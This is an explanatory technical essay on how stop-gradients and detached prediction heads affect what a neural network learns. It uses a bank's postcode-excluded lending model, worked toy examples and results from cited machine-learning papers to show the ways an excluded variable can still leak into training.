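# Stop-gradients and detached prediction heads: can they keep a variable out of what a model learns to optimise?

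## What is a detached prediction head for?

A detached prediction head is a small component of a neural network that learns to predict some quantity from the network's internal calculations without altering them. Engineers make one by placing a stop-gradient, a one-line operation in the training software, between the component and the layers beneath it. They usually use it to measure what a network has learned, or to add a side prediction whose mistakes would otherwise disturb the main task. It might also let one part of a model use sensitive information while the rest trains as though that part were absent, so that the information stays in the system without shaping what the system learns to optimise.

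### How a network with heads learns

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer turns one list of numbers into another, using adjustable connection strengths called weights. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), learning algorithms adjust the weights when the model makes mistakes, and useful features emerge in the process. In an image model, for example, the first layers might come to detect edges, and deeper ones faces.

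Several tasks can use the same set of layers, called the shared network. Prediction heads sit on top of it, and each one turns the shared network's output into a particular prediction.

Suppose a bank builds such a model for lending. The shared network takes in an applicant's income, debts and credit history and produces, say, 200 numbers. The main head turns those numbers into a score for how likely the applicant is to repay. An extra head uses the same numbers and the applicant's postcode to forecast demand for bank branches near the applicant's home. The bank is happy for postcodes to affect where it opens branches, but not who gets a loan. The postcode is therefore an excluded variable, meaning a quantity that the designers let one component use but do not want shaping the main objective.

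A loss is a number that measures error, and training is the attempt to make it small. The bank has two. The main loss compares repayment scores with what past borrowers did, and the head loss compares forecast branch demand with actual demand. The simplest plan is to train everything together on a sum:

total loss = main loss + λ × head loss

where λ is a setting that fixes how much the branch forecast counts.

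A weight's gradient is the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. Gradient descent moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then recomputes the gradients and repeats, many thousands of times. Backpropagation makes this practical by working backwards from the loss through the layers, multiplying rates of change. A weight in the shared network affects the total loss through both the repayment head and the branch head, so its gradient is the sum of the contributions from those two paths.

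In the ordinary arrangement, errors in the branch forecast change the shared network. Those errors depend on the postcode, so the changes do too. Over time, the 200 numbers would encode whatever facts about an applicant help predict branch use in a given district, and the repayment head uses the same 200 numbers.

A stop-gradient cuts the path back from the branch head. It passes its input along unchanged in the forward pass, but its derivative is set to zero in the backward pass. This lets a programmer "pretend that the value was a constant", in the words of TensorFlow's *tf.stop_gradient* documentation. The documentation for JAX, another library for building and training networks, gives the example of squaring 3. The result is 9 and the gradient is 6, because increasing the 3 to 3.001 raises the square by about 0.006. With a stop-gradient around the input, the result is still 9 but the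 software reports a gradient of 0. Changing the input would still change the result, but the training procedure no longer takes that effect into account.

In the bank's model, the stop-gradient goes between the shared network and the branch head. The head still receives the same 200 numbers and learns from its own errors, but backpropagation from its loss stops before it reaches the shared network. The JAX guide to differentiation suggests the operation for cases where a programmer wants one loss to affect only some of a network's weights because a different loss trains the others. The main loss continues to change the shared network, which, under certain conditions, loses only the direct correction from the branch forecast.

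### Why keep a variable and fence it off?

Postcode is a realistic example of a variable to exclude. In a 2023 poll of 2,000 UK adults, 70% thought it unfair for a person's postcode or location to lower their credit score (Responsible Finance, *UK public think credit scores unfair as organisations call for reform*, 2023). Postcode can also stand in for legally protected characteristics such as race or disability, according to a 2023 report for the Financial Services Consumer Panel, which represents consumers to the UK's financial regulator.

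Postcodes may well predict default. In *A Literature Review on Bias in Supervised Machine Learning*, a research note from the regulator, Bogiatzis-Gibbons, Charles and colleagues (2024) point to a history of redlining by UK landlords, who shut people out by district. That history could have left lasting differences in risk between the areas where ethnic minorities tend to live and other areas. A model rewarded for accuracy would use such a pattern if it could. They also warn that a difference between groups is not unfair in itself, since living in the country or the city may justify a different insurance price. No property of the data settles whether to exclude the postcode, so the bank has to make that judgement.

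Designers also detach prediction heads for reasons unrelated to fairness. An, Wang and colleagues (*Wiring Matters*, 2026) gave a robot's control network an extra head that predicted where the gripper would next make contact. When that head's gradients reached the shared network, the robot succeeded on 85.5% of tasks, compared with 93.1% without the head.

Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues list removing features among the standard remedies for bias, and it may be the right answer for some models. But if the bank deletes the variable, its branch forecast gets worse, or it has to build and maintain a second model for that forecast. The bank also loses a way to check its own lending. In the same research note, they find several workable ways to measure and reduce bias when a firm holds or can estimate the characteristic in question. When it cannot, they find only two weaker fallbacks, pooled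 industry knowledge and expert intuition about which inputs look suspicious.

In the robot experiment, success rose to 96.2% with the stop-gradient in place and one of the head's internal features fed back to the controller. That was about three points above the version without a head, which gives a rough estimate of how much performance a model can lose when its head is dropped. The bank could not copy that arrangement because it wants to keep the branch head's features out of the loan score.

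Deleting a variable may also achieve less than it appears to, because its proxies remain: other inputs that can stand in for it. The regulator's researchers cite US work in which more complex credit models disadvantaged minority borrowers partly by inferring race from other inputs.

### Detaching is a choice

A head can be attached or detached, and good engineers have gone both ways.

The simplest example of a detached prediction head is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train on a network's internal numbers to find out what information they contain. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. They required that probes never influence the model they measure, and gave TensorFlow's stop-gradient as one way to ensure this. By contrast, one of the networks they measured,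 the image classifier Inception v3, has an auxiliary branch whose errors do help train the network, and which engineers can discard after training.

Researchers often fit probes to a frozen model, one whose weights no longer change, and some now use such probes as live safety monitors, as described in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). Fitting a probe can't alter a frozen model, so a stop-gradient is useful only when the head and the network train at the same time.

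AlphaFold 3, a system from Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs that predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules, has a detached confidence head that estimates how wrong each predicted structure is likely to be. *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler et al., 2024) marks the stopped gradient with a stop sign in its diagram of the training set-up. *Boltz-1 Democratizing Biomolecular Interaction Modeling* reports that AlphaFold 3 stops every gradient from the confidence task to the rest of the model. The Boltz-1 developers went further and trained their confidence model separately. One plausible reason for stopping these gradients is that the network could otherwise lower the confidence loss by producing structures whose errors are easy to predict, whether or not the structures are accurate.

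Ilia Larchenko made the opposite choice for a clothes-folding robot that took first place among 62 teams in the online round of a 2026 competition. In *Learning to Fold* (Larchenko, 2026), the network that picks the robot's movements also has heads that predict whether the attempt will succeed, how far along it is and what type of garment is on the table, and all their gradients flow into the shared network. Larchenko reasons that predicting success takes much the same understanding of the scene as choosing the next movement, so the heads' errors are a useful training signal for both. Larchenko kept the heads from dominating by giving them small weights in the total loss, such as 0.05 for the success head, compared with 1.0 for the movements.

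The design's only stop-gradient is between the success head and a head that estimates how much better or worse a planned movement will turn out than the success head predicted. It keeps the second head's errors from changing the success head's estimate. The competition result shows that a strong system can be built around attached heads, but not that they were the better option, because Larchenko ran few controlled comparisons.

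For the bank, a small λ would be a poor substitute for a stop-gradient. It shrinks each correction from the branch forecast, but thousands of small corrections in a consistent direction can still add up.

### Three things called "the objective"

People use "objective" to mean at least three things, and a claim about stop-gradients can be true for one meaning and false for another.

The written loss is the formula in the code. Adding a stop-gradient does not change its value, because every number in the forward pass stays the same.

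The update direction is the way training actually moves the weights. This is what a stop-gradient changes.

The learned objective is what the trained model actually favours, as shown by its behaviour or its scores. For the bank, the test is whether applicants from different districts who are equally likely to repay get different scores.

Blocking gradients can change the direction of a network's updates, and so what it learns, even when the written loss stays the same. In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) trained networks that make a prediction at every position in a sequence. Normally, an error at a late position also adjusts the calculations at earlier ones. The researchers blocked those gradients but kept the same loss, summed over all positions. They then built an artificial task that a network can do well only by working out certain values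 early and storing them for later. Ordinary networks learned to do this, with errors between 0.003 and 0.096. Networks with the blocked gradients barely learned the task, with errors between 0.97 and 1.26, where always answering zero would give an error of 1.26.

On ordinary text, blocking the gradients made much less difference in small models of the GPT-2 class, because the features that help to predict the next word were also useful for later words. The effect grew with scale, and was no longer negligible in a model with 2.8 billion weights. Blocking a gradient therefore matters a great deal when nothing else would produce the feature, but much less when the main task produces it anyway. Which case applies to a bank's postcodes has to be tested.

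The learned objective can also differ from the written loss when no stop-gradient is involved. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an agent that researchers trained to collect a coin, which was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that this can happen because a model's own objective has to agree with the training loss only on the training data. A classifier can therefore learn the rule that white animals are dogs if that rule fits its training pictures. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that, with limited data, computing power and model capacity, a trained model almost surely fails to satisfy its written objective exactly, however carefully people specify it.

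Probing a network's internal numbers is not enough to identify the objective it has learned. High probe accuracy shows that a property can be extracted from those numbers but, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes, not that the model relies on it. Alain and Bengio found usable information even in an untrained network for recognising handwritten digits, whose random layers cut a probe's error from 8% to 2%. If a probe could recover postcodes from the bank's 200 numbers, that would be a reason to worry, but we would have to examine the loan scores to tell whether the model uses them.

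Gradient descent on a single model is an inner loop. Around it there is nearly always an outer loop, meaning any process, human or automatic, that uses the results of training to choose settings, weights or models. Abramson and colleagues, for example, used a weighted average of several performance measures to choose which saved version of AlphaFold 3 to keep. No gradient passes through a choice like that, so a stop-gradient has nothing to block. If the bank trains ten models and keeps the one with the best combined score for repayment and branch demand, the postcode can affect which loan model the bank keeps, even though no gradient from the branch head reached any of them.

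A stop-gradient acts on the update direction, and only within the inner loop. The bank cares about the learned objective, and it is still an open question whether controlling the update direction is enough to protect that objective.

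## What exactly does a stop-gradient guarantee?

A stop-gradient guarantees that the head's error adds nothing to the shared network's gradient at a single training step. A broader claim, such as that postcodes never influenced a bank's repayment model, is true only if this holds at every step and several other things stay fixed.

### One step, worked by hand

The bank's model can be reduced to a toy version with three weights. The shared network has one weight, θ, and turns an input x into r = θx. The main head outputs r, and its target is 3. The branch head has the other two weights, φ and ψ. It receives r and the excluded variable v, and predicts q = φr + ψv, with a target of 5. Both losses are squared errors, and the total loss is their unweighted sum.

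θ, φ and ψ all start at 1, and x = 2, so r = 2. The gradient of the main loss with respect to θ is 2 × (r − 3) × x = 2 × (−1) × 2 = −4. The minus sign means a larger θ would lower the loss, so training will raise θ.

Suppose v = 1. The head predicts q = 3, which is 2 below the target of 5. Its loss depends on θ through r, and the gradient with respect to θ is 2 × (q − 5) × φ × x = 2 × (−2) × 1 × 2 = −8. If v = 4 and nothing else changes, the head predicts 6, which is 1 above the target, and the gradient is +4.

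| Gradient on θ | v = 1 | v = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| From the main loss | −4 | −4 |
| From the head loss | −8 | +4 |
| Total, head attached | −12 | 0 |
| Total, head detached | −4 | −4 |

The gradient on the shared weight is −4 whatever the value of v when the head is detached. Attaching the head makes the gradient depend on v, with one value tripling it and the other reducing it to zero.

The head still learns from v. At a learning rate of 0.01, one step takes φ to 1.08 if v = 1 and to 0.96 if v = 4. But in both cases θ goes to 1.04 and its next gradient is −3.68, because the formula for θ's gradient contains neither v nor the head's weights. θ takes the same values in both runs until it reaches 1.5, where the main prediction is exactly right.

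A changed update does not always change the result, though. If the attached model settles, it also settles at θ = 1.5, because the head can fit its one target from any r, which leaves only the main error to correct. If we freeze φ and ψ at 1, the final θ depends on v. It is 1.75 when v = 1 and 1 when v = 4. A real head has to fit thousands of applicants and can't fit them all perfectly, so I expect its errors to keep affecting the shared weights.

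### The guarantee is conditional

The same reasoning works for a network of any size. Let θₜ be the shared weights after t steps, mₜ the optimiser's state, Bₜ the batch of main-task examples used at that step, and h the hyperparameters, which are settings fixed outside gradient training. (The optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. Many optimisers keep running averages of past gradients, and those averages are the state.) Each step then has the form

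(θₜ₊₁, mₜ₊₁) = U(θₜ, mₜ, Bₜ, h)

When the head is detached, v appears nowhere on the right-hand side, so two runs that agree before a step also agree after it and after every later step. The excluded variable can change the final shared weights only by changing one of the items below, which makes each item a possible leak.

- The starting weights. The bank might begin from an older model that it trained with the branch head attached.
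- The main-task data. Income or credit history may be a proxy for postcode. Anything else that enters the main loss also counts as data, including a head's output if engineers feed it back, as An and colleagues did with their robot.
- The order of the data, if someone sorts the applicants by district.
- The hyperparameters, if someone tunes them on a score that includes the branch forecast.
- The optimiser's state, if it carries over from an attached run. Gradient clipping, which caps the size of an update, can also mix the two losses if the cap covers all the weights together.
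- The stopping time, if training ends when the combined error stops improving.
- The choice among runs, as with the bank's ten models.

The argument also assumes that training works by gradients, since a method that never computes them leaves a stop-gradient nothing to remove.

Work on auditing contains much the same list. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) sets out what a record of a training run must contain, including the loss function, the random seeds, the training items and their order, and any running information the optimiser keeps. A seed is the number that starts a program's random choices. According to *We need to talk about random seeds* (2022), it can determine the starting weights, the order of the batches and which units the network randomly switches off during training. Engineers also typically choose among runs by trying several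 seeds and keeping the one that does best on held-out data.

It is easy to omit something from the list of what determines a model's final weights. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) examined retrained copies of Pythia-160M, a small public language model. One group of copies had the same starting weights and data order as the original, yet finished about as far from it as copies trained on the data in a different order. Whatever the cause, matching those two items did not fix the final weights. The paper discusses the mismatch in a passage on the history of Adam, a common optimiser that keeps running averages.

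The guarantee can also fail in ways that hardly matter. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) proposes computing the random seed that sets the order of the training data from the dataset, so that a developer can prove which data went into a model. Changing a single bit of the data then changes the whole order. If a bank did this with files that had a postcode column, correcting one mistyped postcode would reshuffle all the applicants and alter the shared weights, even if the stop-gradient worked as intended. That would break the guarantee as stated, but the change would be noise and teach the model nothing about districts. The leaks that matter are those that push the weights in a consistent direction.

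### Updates that follow no single loss

A stop-gradient changes the updates but not the written loss, so the solutions with the lowest loss stay the same. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) points this out for a model that grades the steps of a chain of reasoning. Often the new updates are not gradient descent on any loss.

A stop-gradient returns its input unchanged but is treated as having a slope of 0. No ordinary mathematical function does both, because a function that returns its input unchanged has a slope of 1. For this reason Treutlein and Hudson, in *stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, treat the stop-gradient as a convention of notation. Shen, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *How I learned to stop worrying and love StopGrads*, define the convention exactly. They make two copies of the weights and use one inside the stop-gradients and the other everywhere else.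 They then differentiate with respect to the outside copy only, and set the two equal afterwards. The result is called a semi-gradient, and updates that follow one may circle for ever without making progress.

Training with stop-gradients may not minimise any single function. Suppose training adjusts a number a to reduce (a − sg(b))² and a number b to reduce (b + sg(a))², where sg is the stop-gradient. The gradient for a is 2(a − b), and the gradient for b is 2(b + a). If both were partial derivatives of one smooth function, the derivative of the first with respect to b would equal the derivative of the second with respect to a. These derivatives are −2 and 2, so no single function is being minimised.

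If training starts at a = 1 and b = 0 with a learning rate of 0.1, the first step gives a = 0.8 and b = −0.2, and the second gives a = 0.6 and b = −0.32. Both numbers eventually spiral in to 0, although b started at 0 and training first moved it away. Without the stop-gradients, the two losses add up to 2a² + 2b², and training moves in a straight line to the same point.

Flipping one sign makes b reduce (b − sg(a))². Both cross-derivatives are then −2, and the updates are exactly the gradient of (a − b)². Deleting the stop-gradients would only double the size of each step, so a stop-gradient doesn't always change the direction of training.

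Ponce, Terver and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Perspectives on Non-Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning*, applied the same test of unequal cross-derivatives to a family of image and video models that rely on stop-gradients. They proved that training such a model does not, in general, minimise its written loss or any other smooth function. Balduzzi, Czarnecki and colleagues (2020), in *Smooth markets*, point out that any smooth rule for updating weights is the gradient of some expression containing stop-gradients. We therefore learn very little from the presence of stop-gradients in a training program until we know where they are.

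The bank's design also has no single loss. In the three-weight example with v = 1, raising θ changes the gradient on ψ at a rate of 4, but raising ψ doesn't change the gradient on θ. Because the dependence runs only one way, this is one of the better-behaved cases. The shared network does ordinary gradient descent on the main loss, and the head adapts to the numbers it receives.

Balduzzi and colleagues studied a two-player game with this one-way structure, in which the second player's payoff does not depend on the first player. Both players settled when they learned at the same rate. When the second player learned at an eighth of the speed, the first became so sensitive to noise that it did not stay at its resting point for long. In the bank's model, this kind of instability would affect the branch forecast but not the loan score.

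### What "optimise" can still mean

If no single loss is going down, "what the model optimises" usually refers instead to a Nash equilibrium, a resting point where each part is the best it can be given the current state of the others. *Partial Agency*, a 2019 post on AI alignment, described stop-gradients in these terms, with the system optimising through one channel of influence and taking the other as given.

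A resting point need not have the lowest loss available. Treutlein and Hudson show this for a forecaster whose predictions affect the outcome. Suppose that announcing a probability p of a run on a bank makes the true probability 0.2 + 0.5p, and that training penalises the squared error of the forecast. If p = 0.4, the true probability is also 0.4, so the forecast is accurate, with an expected penalty of 0.24. Announcing 0 makes the true probability 0.2, so the forecast is false, but the expected penalty is only 0.2. Gradient descent drives p down to 0 if the gradient includes p's effect on the true probability, but p comes to rest at 0.4 if a stop-gradient on the true probability removes that effect from the gradient.

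Shen and colleagues prove a general version of this for a broad class of squared-error losses in which the network's output helps set its target and the target is detached. Training has a fixed point exactly where the output equals its target.

Removing the stop-gradient can change where training settles. *Flow Map Learning via Nongradient Vector Flow* (Goldstein, Uppal and colleagues, 2026) works through a case from image generation, where a network learns to turn random noise into realistic data in a few steps. The data followed a bell curve with a mean of 0.5 and a spread of 1.0. With the stop-gradient, the correct curve was the only resting point. When the stop-gradient was removed, training followed the full gradient of the written loss and settled on the right mean but the wrong spread, about 0.41.

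All of this assumes that the weights eventually stop changing, which may not happen. Ponce and colleagues trained a video model with a stop-gradient for 300,000 steps, and its weights kept changing throughout. The written loss reached its lowest value early, while accuracy at recognising actions rose and then fell late in training. In a run like that, "what the model optimises" can at best describe the direction in which the updates tend to push the weights.

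### Collapse in self-supervised learning

The clearest evidence that blocking a gradient changes what a network learns comes from self-supervised learning, in which a network trains on images without labels. A common method trains the network to give similar outputs for two altered versions of the same picture, such as two different crops. The network can minimise this loss perfectly by giving every picture the same output, a useless solution called collapse.

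Chen and He (2020), in *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning*, built a system of this kind called SimSiam. A small predictor takes the network's output for one version of a picture and is trained to match the output for the other version, which has a stop-gradient applied to it. To see what the network had learned, they froze it and fitted a probe to its outputs. The probe correctly classified 67.7% of pictures from ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 categories. When they repeated the training without the stop-gradient and changed nothing else, the loss quickly fell to its minimum, the outputs became the same for every picture, and accuracy dropped to 0.1%, the rate for random guessing.

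With a stop-gradient in place, the collapsed solution still has the lowest possible loss, but training usually doesn't reach it. In *A Minimal Model of Representation Collapse*, Yao, Li and Liu (2026) trained a model on handwritten digits that learns a position for each picture and each class label. Without the stop-gradient, accuracy rose and then declined while the loss kept falling. With it, accuracy held steady at a high level and the loss stayed higher. This was a single run of 200 passes through the data, and they note that rare collapses can still happen.

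Halvagal, Laborieux and Zenke (2022), in *Implicit variance regularization in non-contrastive SSL*, derived equations for how this works in a simplified linear network with a squared-error loss. Let s measure how much one feature varies between pictures. With the stop-gradient, the feature's growth rate is proportional to s(1 − s), so it grows when s is below 1, shrinks when s is above 1 and settles at 1. Without it, the rate is proportional to −(1 − s)², which is never positive, and the feature fades towards zero. SimSiam uses a different measure of similarity, for which the equations predict that the largest feature grows without limit when the stop-gradient is removed.

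A stop-gradient does not rule out collapse. When Chen and He kept the stop-gradient but removed the predictor, accuracy was again 0.1%. Their loss treats the two versions symmetrically, so without the predictor, the stop-gradient halves the size of the updates but doesn't change their direction. This is the same as the a and b example with the sign flipped. Ponce and colleagues ran 10,000 simulations of a small linear model with both a stop-gradient and a predictor, and 82% of runs reached a useful solution while the rest collapsed.

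Researchers still disagree about why the method works. Chen and He suggested that the stop-gradient makes training alternate between two simpler problems. *How Does SimSiam Avoid Collapse Without Negative Samples?* (2022) disputes this explanation. In *Bridging the Gap from Asymmetry Tricks to Decorrelation Principles*, Liu, Suganuma and Okatani argue that the stop-gradient and predictor together discourage features that duplicate one another. They replaced the stop-gradient with an explicit penalty on correlated features and got comparable results on ImageNet. If they are right, the stop-gradient acts like an extra term in the objective that does not appear in the written loss.

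## Can a detached output still steer training?

A detached head still produces an output, which engineers can use elsewhere in training. If that output enters the main loss, the loss then depends on the excluded variable, and the shared network learns from that loss.

Suppose the bank multiplies the main loss in the three-weight example by the detached branch forecast, so that applicants near busy branches count for more. The forecast was 3 when v = 1 and 6 when v = 4, so the gradient on θ changes from −4 in both cases to −12 and −24 respectively. The head's own error still adds nothing to that gradient.

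### The reward in reinforcement learning

A whole branch of machine learning relies on numbers of this kind. In reinforcement learning, a model tries actions and receives a reward, a number that scores the result. The rule it uses to choose actions is its policy. The policy-gradient formula, as Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, state it, is:

gradient of expected reward = average of (reward × gradient of the log-probability of the action taken)

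The software differentiates only the log-probability, so the reward doesn't need a formula and can come from a game's score or a person's opinion. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, derives the rule from the fact that the gradient of log p is the gradient of p divided by p. Dividing by p corrects for the policy taking likely actions more often.

Suppose a policy has one weight, θ, and picks action A with probability p = 1/(1 + e^−θ) and action B otherwise. The gradient of the log-probability is 1 − p for A and −p for B. If p is 0.5, A earns a reward of 1 and B earns 0, the average of reward times gradient is 0.5 × 1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0 × (−0.5) = 0.25, so training makes A more likely. If we swap the rewards, the average is −0.25 and training makes B more likely. The log-probability gradients are the same in both cases, so the reward sets the objective even though it enters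 only as a multiplier.

The multiplier is often a prediction. According to *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), most policy-gradient algorithms replace the actual total reward with a learned estimate of how good an action is. If that estimate depends on an excluded variable, the policy will too.

A detached number doesn't change the average direction of training if it shifts every action's reward equally, though it does change individual updates. For example, engineers commonly reduce noise by subtracting from the reward an estimate of how good the situation is, which is the same whichever action the policy takes. Subtracting 0.4 from both rewards above gives 0.6 and −0.4, and the average update is still 0.25.

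### Weights

Detached values can also steer training without rewards. Suppose a model consists of one constant, c, and has to fit two targets, 0 and 10. With equal weights, the squared error is lowest at c = 5. No gradient passes through detached weights of 1 and 3, but they change the slope of the loss to 2c + 6(c − 10), which is zero at c = 7.5.

A model that could give a different answer for each target would reach 0 and 10 whatever the weights, so weights matter most where a model has to compromise. A loan model has to compromise constantly, because some applicants with identical records repay and others don't. If the weights depend on postcode, the score these applicants share will shift towards the outcomes in the heavily weighted districts.

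Engineers usually detach the weight on a loss because training could otherwise reduce the loss by shrinking that weight. Xiao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Latent Visual Reasoning*, derive this for a model that answers questions about images. Before it answers, the model produces eight lists of numbers, called latent tokens, in place of written reasoning. An extra loss trains each token to resemble the relevant part of the image more than it resembles other images. A token's loss gets a larger weight if the model attends to that token more when processing the correct answer than its own wrong answers.

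Let w be a token's weight and h its loss. By the product rule, the gradient of w × h is

w × (gradient of h) + h × (gradient of w)

The first term reduces the token's error. The second changes the weight w, and since h is never negative, training can lower the loss by shrinking w without reducing the error. A stop-gradient on w removes the second term, but w still scales each token's error in the first.

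Detaching the weights doesn't freeze them. The software recomputes them at every update, using a network that other parts of the loss and changes to shared parameters have since altered. The stop-gradient removes only the direct path from this part of the loss to the weights.

With detached weights, the model averaged 63.7% on five benchmarks. It averaged 62.6% without the stop-gradient and 62.4% when every token had the same weight. The 1.3-point gap between detached and equal weights is well above the spread of about 0.2 points that Xiao and colleagues found when they repeated the full method with three random seeds. The equal weights added up to a larger total, so the gap may partly reflect the amount of supervision as well as how it was distributed across tokens.

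A stop-gradient can sometimes prevent an update from moving a value in the wrong direction. The step grader in *The Weakest Link Tells It All* combines the error probabilities of individual steps into one probability that the whole solution is wrong, giving more weight to steps that look worse. Suppose two steps have error probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, with weights of 0.95 and 0.05. If the weights are detached, an update that raises the combined probability pushes both error probabilities up, in proportion to the weights. Without the stop-gradient, the paper's formula gives gradients of about 1.09 and −0.09, so the same update pushes the second step's error probability down.

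### A weight that changes the goal

Wu, Zhou and their co-authors used a detached weight to change what a language model optimises during supervised fine-tuning, a training stage in which the model learns to copy example answers one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The ordinary loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the correct token. They multiplied this loss by a detached copy of p.

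The gradient of −log p is −1/p times the gradient of p. Weighting the loss by a detached p cancels the 1/p, so training raises p itself instead of log p. In ordinary fine-tuning, the slope of the loss with respect to p is nine times as steep for a token with a probability of 0.1 as for one with a probability of 0.9. The detached weight makes the two slopes equal.

Without the stop-gradient, this loss would be a poor choice. The formula −p log p equals zero when p is 1, but it also approaches zero as p approaches zero. For any p below about 0.37, gradient descent on the full formula would make the correct token less likely.

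The change takes one line of code. Ordinary fine-tuning raised a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model's average accuracy on five benchmarks from 15.92% to 18.01%, while fine-tuning with the detached weight raised it to 31.58%. *Palmyra x6 Technical Report* (2026) describes the same weighting in a 744-billion-parameter model, with a penalty that keeps the model close to its original version because the weighting alone tends to make models drift.

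Li, He and colleagues (2026) prove in *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* that a weight of this sort, if it is zero or more, can strengthen, weaken or cancel the direct push towards an example, but never reverse it. A negative reward can reverse it. The proof covers only each token's own update, and the model as a whole can still move in other ways because tokens share parameters. A weight based on postcodes therefore couldn't directly teach the bank's model to treat a repaid loan as a default, but it could determine whose repayments the model learns from.

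### Targets and filters

Applying a detached weight to a training example is equivalent to changing its target. *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (2026) proves that weighting an example by w gives the same gradient as training at full weight towards a mix of the correct answer (share w) and the model's detached current prediction (share 1 − w). If the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.2 and the weight is 0.5, the mixed target for that token is 0.6.

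Many reinforcement-learning systems use detached predictions as targets outright. They train a network to estimate the total future reward from each situation, and build its targets from estimates of what comes next:

target = reward now + γ × estimated value of the next situation

where γ is a setting that discounts the future. With a reward of 1 and γ = 0.9, an estimate of 5 gives a target of 5.5, and an estimate of 10 gives a target of 10. Bista (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, computes these targets with gradients switched off, and lists letting gradients into the network that supplies them as a common mistake that makes training unstable. The stop-gradient is there so that the estimate can act as a fixed target.

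The bank could do this by accident. It has no repayment records for applicants it turned down, so it might fill the gaps with guesses from a detached head that takes postcodes as input. The main network would then train to reproduce those guesses. Wherever income or credit history helped predict them, the network would learn a pattern about districts as if the bank had observed it.

A filter on the data is a weight that can only be 0 or 1. If we drop the target of 0 from the earlier example, the best constant moves from 5 to 10. Some developers train language models by having the model write many answers, discarding the ones a checker marks wrong, and training the model on the rest. *Think, Prune, Train, Improve* (2025) argues that this approximates policy-gradient training with correctness as the reward. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) treats it as reward-weighted fine-tuning in which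 bad answers have a weight of zero. The training code contains only an ordinary loss for copying examples, so someone who read only that code would miss the part of the objective that the checker supplies.

### Detached predictions as inputs

During training, a language model predicts the next word at every position in a text at once. For a fair test, each prediction may use only the words that come before the one being predicted. In *Kan Extension Transformers*, Mahadevan (2026) studied models that turn the prediction at each position into a list of numbers, detach that list and mix it into the calculations at other positions.

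Suppose the model at position 5 has to predict word 6. Position 8 has already read words 6, 7 and 8, so its detached prediction of word 9 can carry information about word 6. If the model mixes that prediction into position 5, the main loss can train the rest of the network to extract word 6 from it, even without a gradient through the detached prediction.

Perplexity on Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text, fell when the models could use detached predictions from other positions. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next word, and a perplexity of 1 means perfect prediction. One design went from 133.37 to 31.43, and another went from 127.17 to 1.05. Mahadevan attributes the gains mainly to the extra information and does not count them as better language modelling.

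The paper describes predicting and then detaching as a boundary for optimisation but "not by itself a causal boundary". It includes this point in a list of corrections, which suggests that the two are easy to confuse. Mahadevan's test for a fair prediction is that every detached value it uses must be computable from the words available at that point. The equivalent test for the bank is that every number reaching the loan score must be computable without the postcode, which a stop-gradient does not ensure.

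### A head that talks back to a robot

In their robot study, An and colleagues test both the gradient path and the output path. The head predicts the gripper's next contact as a map, which they call an affordance map. They got the correct maps by replaying demonstrations in a simulator that records every contact. The robot does not have this information when it acts.

They detached the head to protect the robot's ability to follow instructions. The controller is built on a model that learned to connect words and images from internet data, and they considered that ability hard to acquire and easy to damage. In an early experiment, success on tasks that depend on the instruction fell from 94% to below 32% when the head's gradients were allowed into the shared network.

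With only a stop-gradient, the head would have had no way to help the robot. So they added a bridge, a learned layer that passes one of the head's internal features to the part of the network that chooses movements. They either added this feature to the existing visual features or joined the two lists and remixed them. For each method, they tried starting the bridge's weights at zero and at random values. These four designs and the version without a head all used the same data, random seed and 20,000 training steps.

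The table gives success rates on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with four sets of tasks. Object and Spatial test whether the robot can handle different objects and layouts, Goal tests whether it follows the instruction, and Long contains tasks with several stages. Each score comes from 500 trials.

| Design | Object | Spatial | Goal | Long | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No head | 98.0 | 98.6 | 90.6 | 85.2 | 93.1 |
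| Head without stop-gradient (preliminary set-up) | 100.0 | 92.0 | 62.0 | 88.0 | 85.5 |
| Detached, joined, zero start | 99.4 | 98.2 | 94.8 | 82.6 | 93.8 |
| Detached, added, zero start | 98.8 | 96.8 | 93.4 | 85.2 | 93.6 |
| Detached, joined, random start | 98.0 | 99.6 | 96.0 | 89.4 | 95.8 |
| Detached, added, random start | 98.8 | 98.4 | 96.2 | 91.4 | 96.2 |

When the bridge's weights started at zero, training raised them to only a few per cent of the strength of the ordinary path. The head reads the same features as the movement controller, so its output could only put the same information in a more convenient form. Near zero, using the bridge barely improved the main loss. To check whether the trained robot used the bridge, the researchers replaced the bridge's feature with zeros. The joined version's success rate went from 94.8% to 95.6% on Goal and from 82.6% to 83.2% on Long, which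 is within the noise.

That version still beat the robot without a head by 4.2 points on Goal. The researchers conclude that training with the head improved the controller, even though the finished robot did not need it. They may be right, but they trained each design only once, and the same version was 2.6 points worse on Long. Chance differences between training runs could account for much of both gaps.

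With a random start, the head's feature instead arrived at full strength from the first step. The main loss began about ten times higher, and the controller adapted to the feature within a few hundred steps. Average success was higher than with a zero start, by 2.0 points for the joined design and 2.7 points for the added one. In a preliminary experiment with a random start, replacing the feature with zeros cut Goal success by 28 points, so the controller had come to depend on it. The contact labels had shaped that feature, so they influenced the robot's behaviour even though the stop-gradient was in place throughout.

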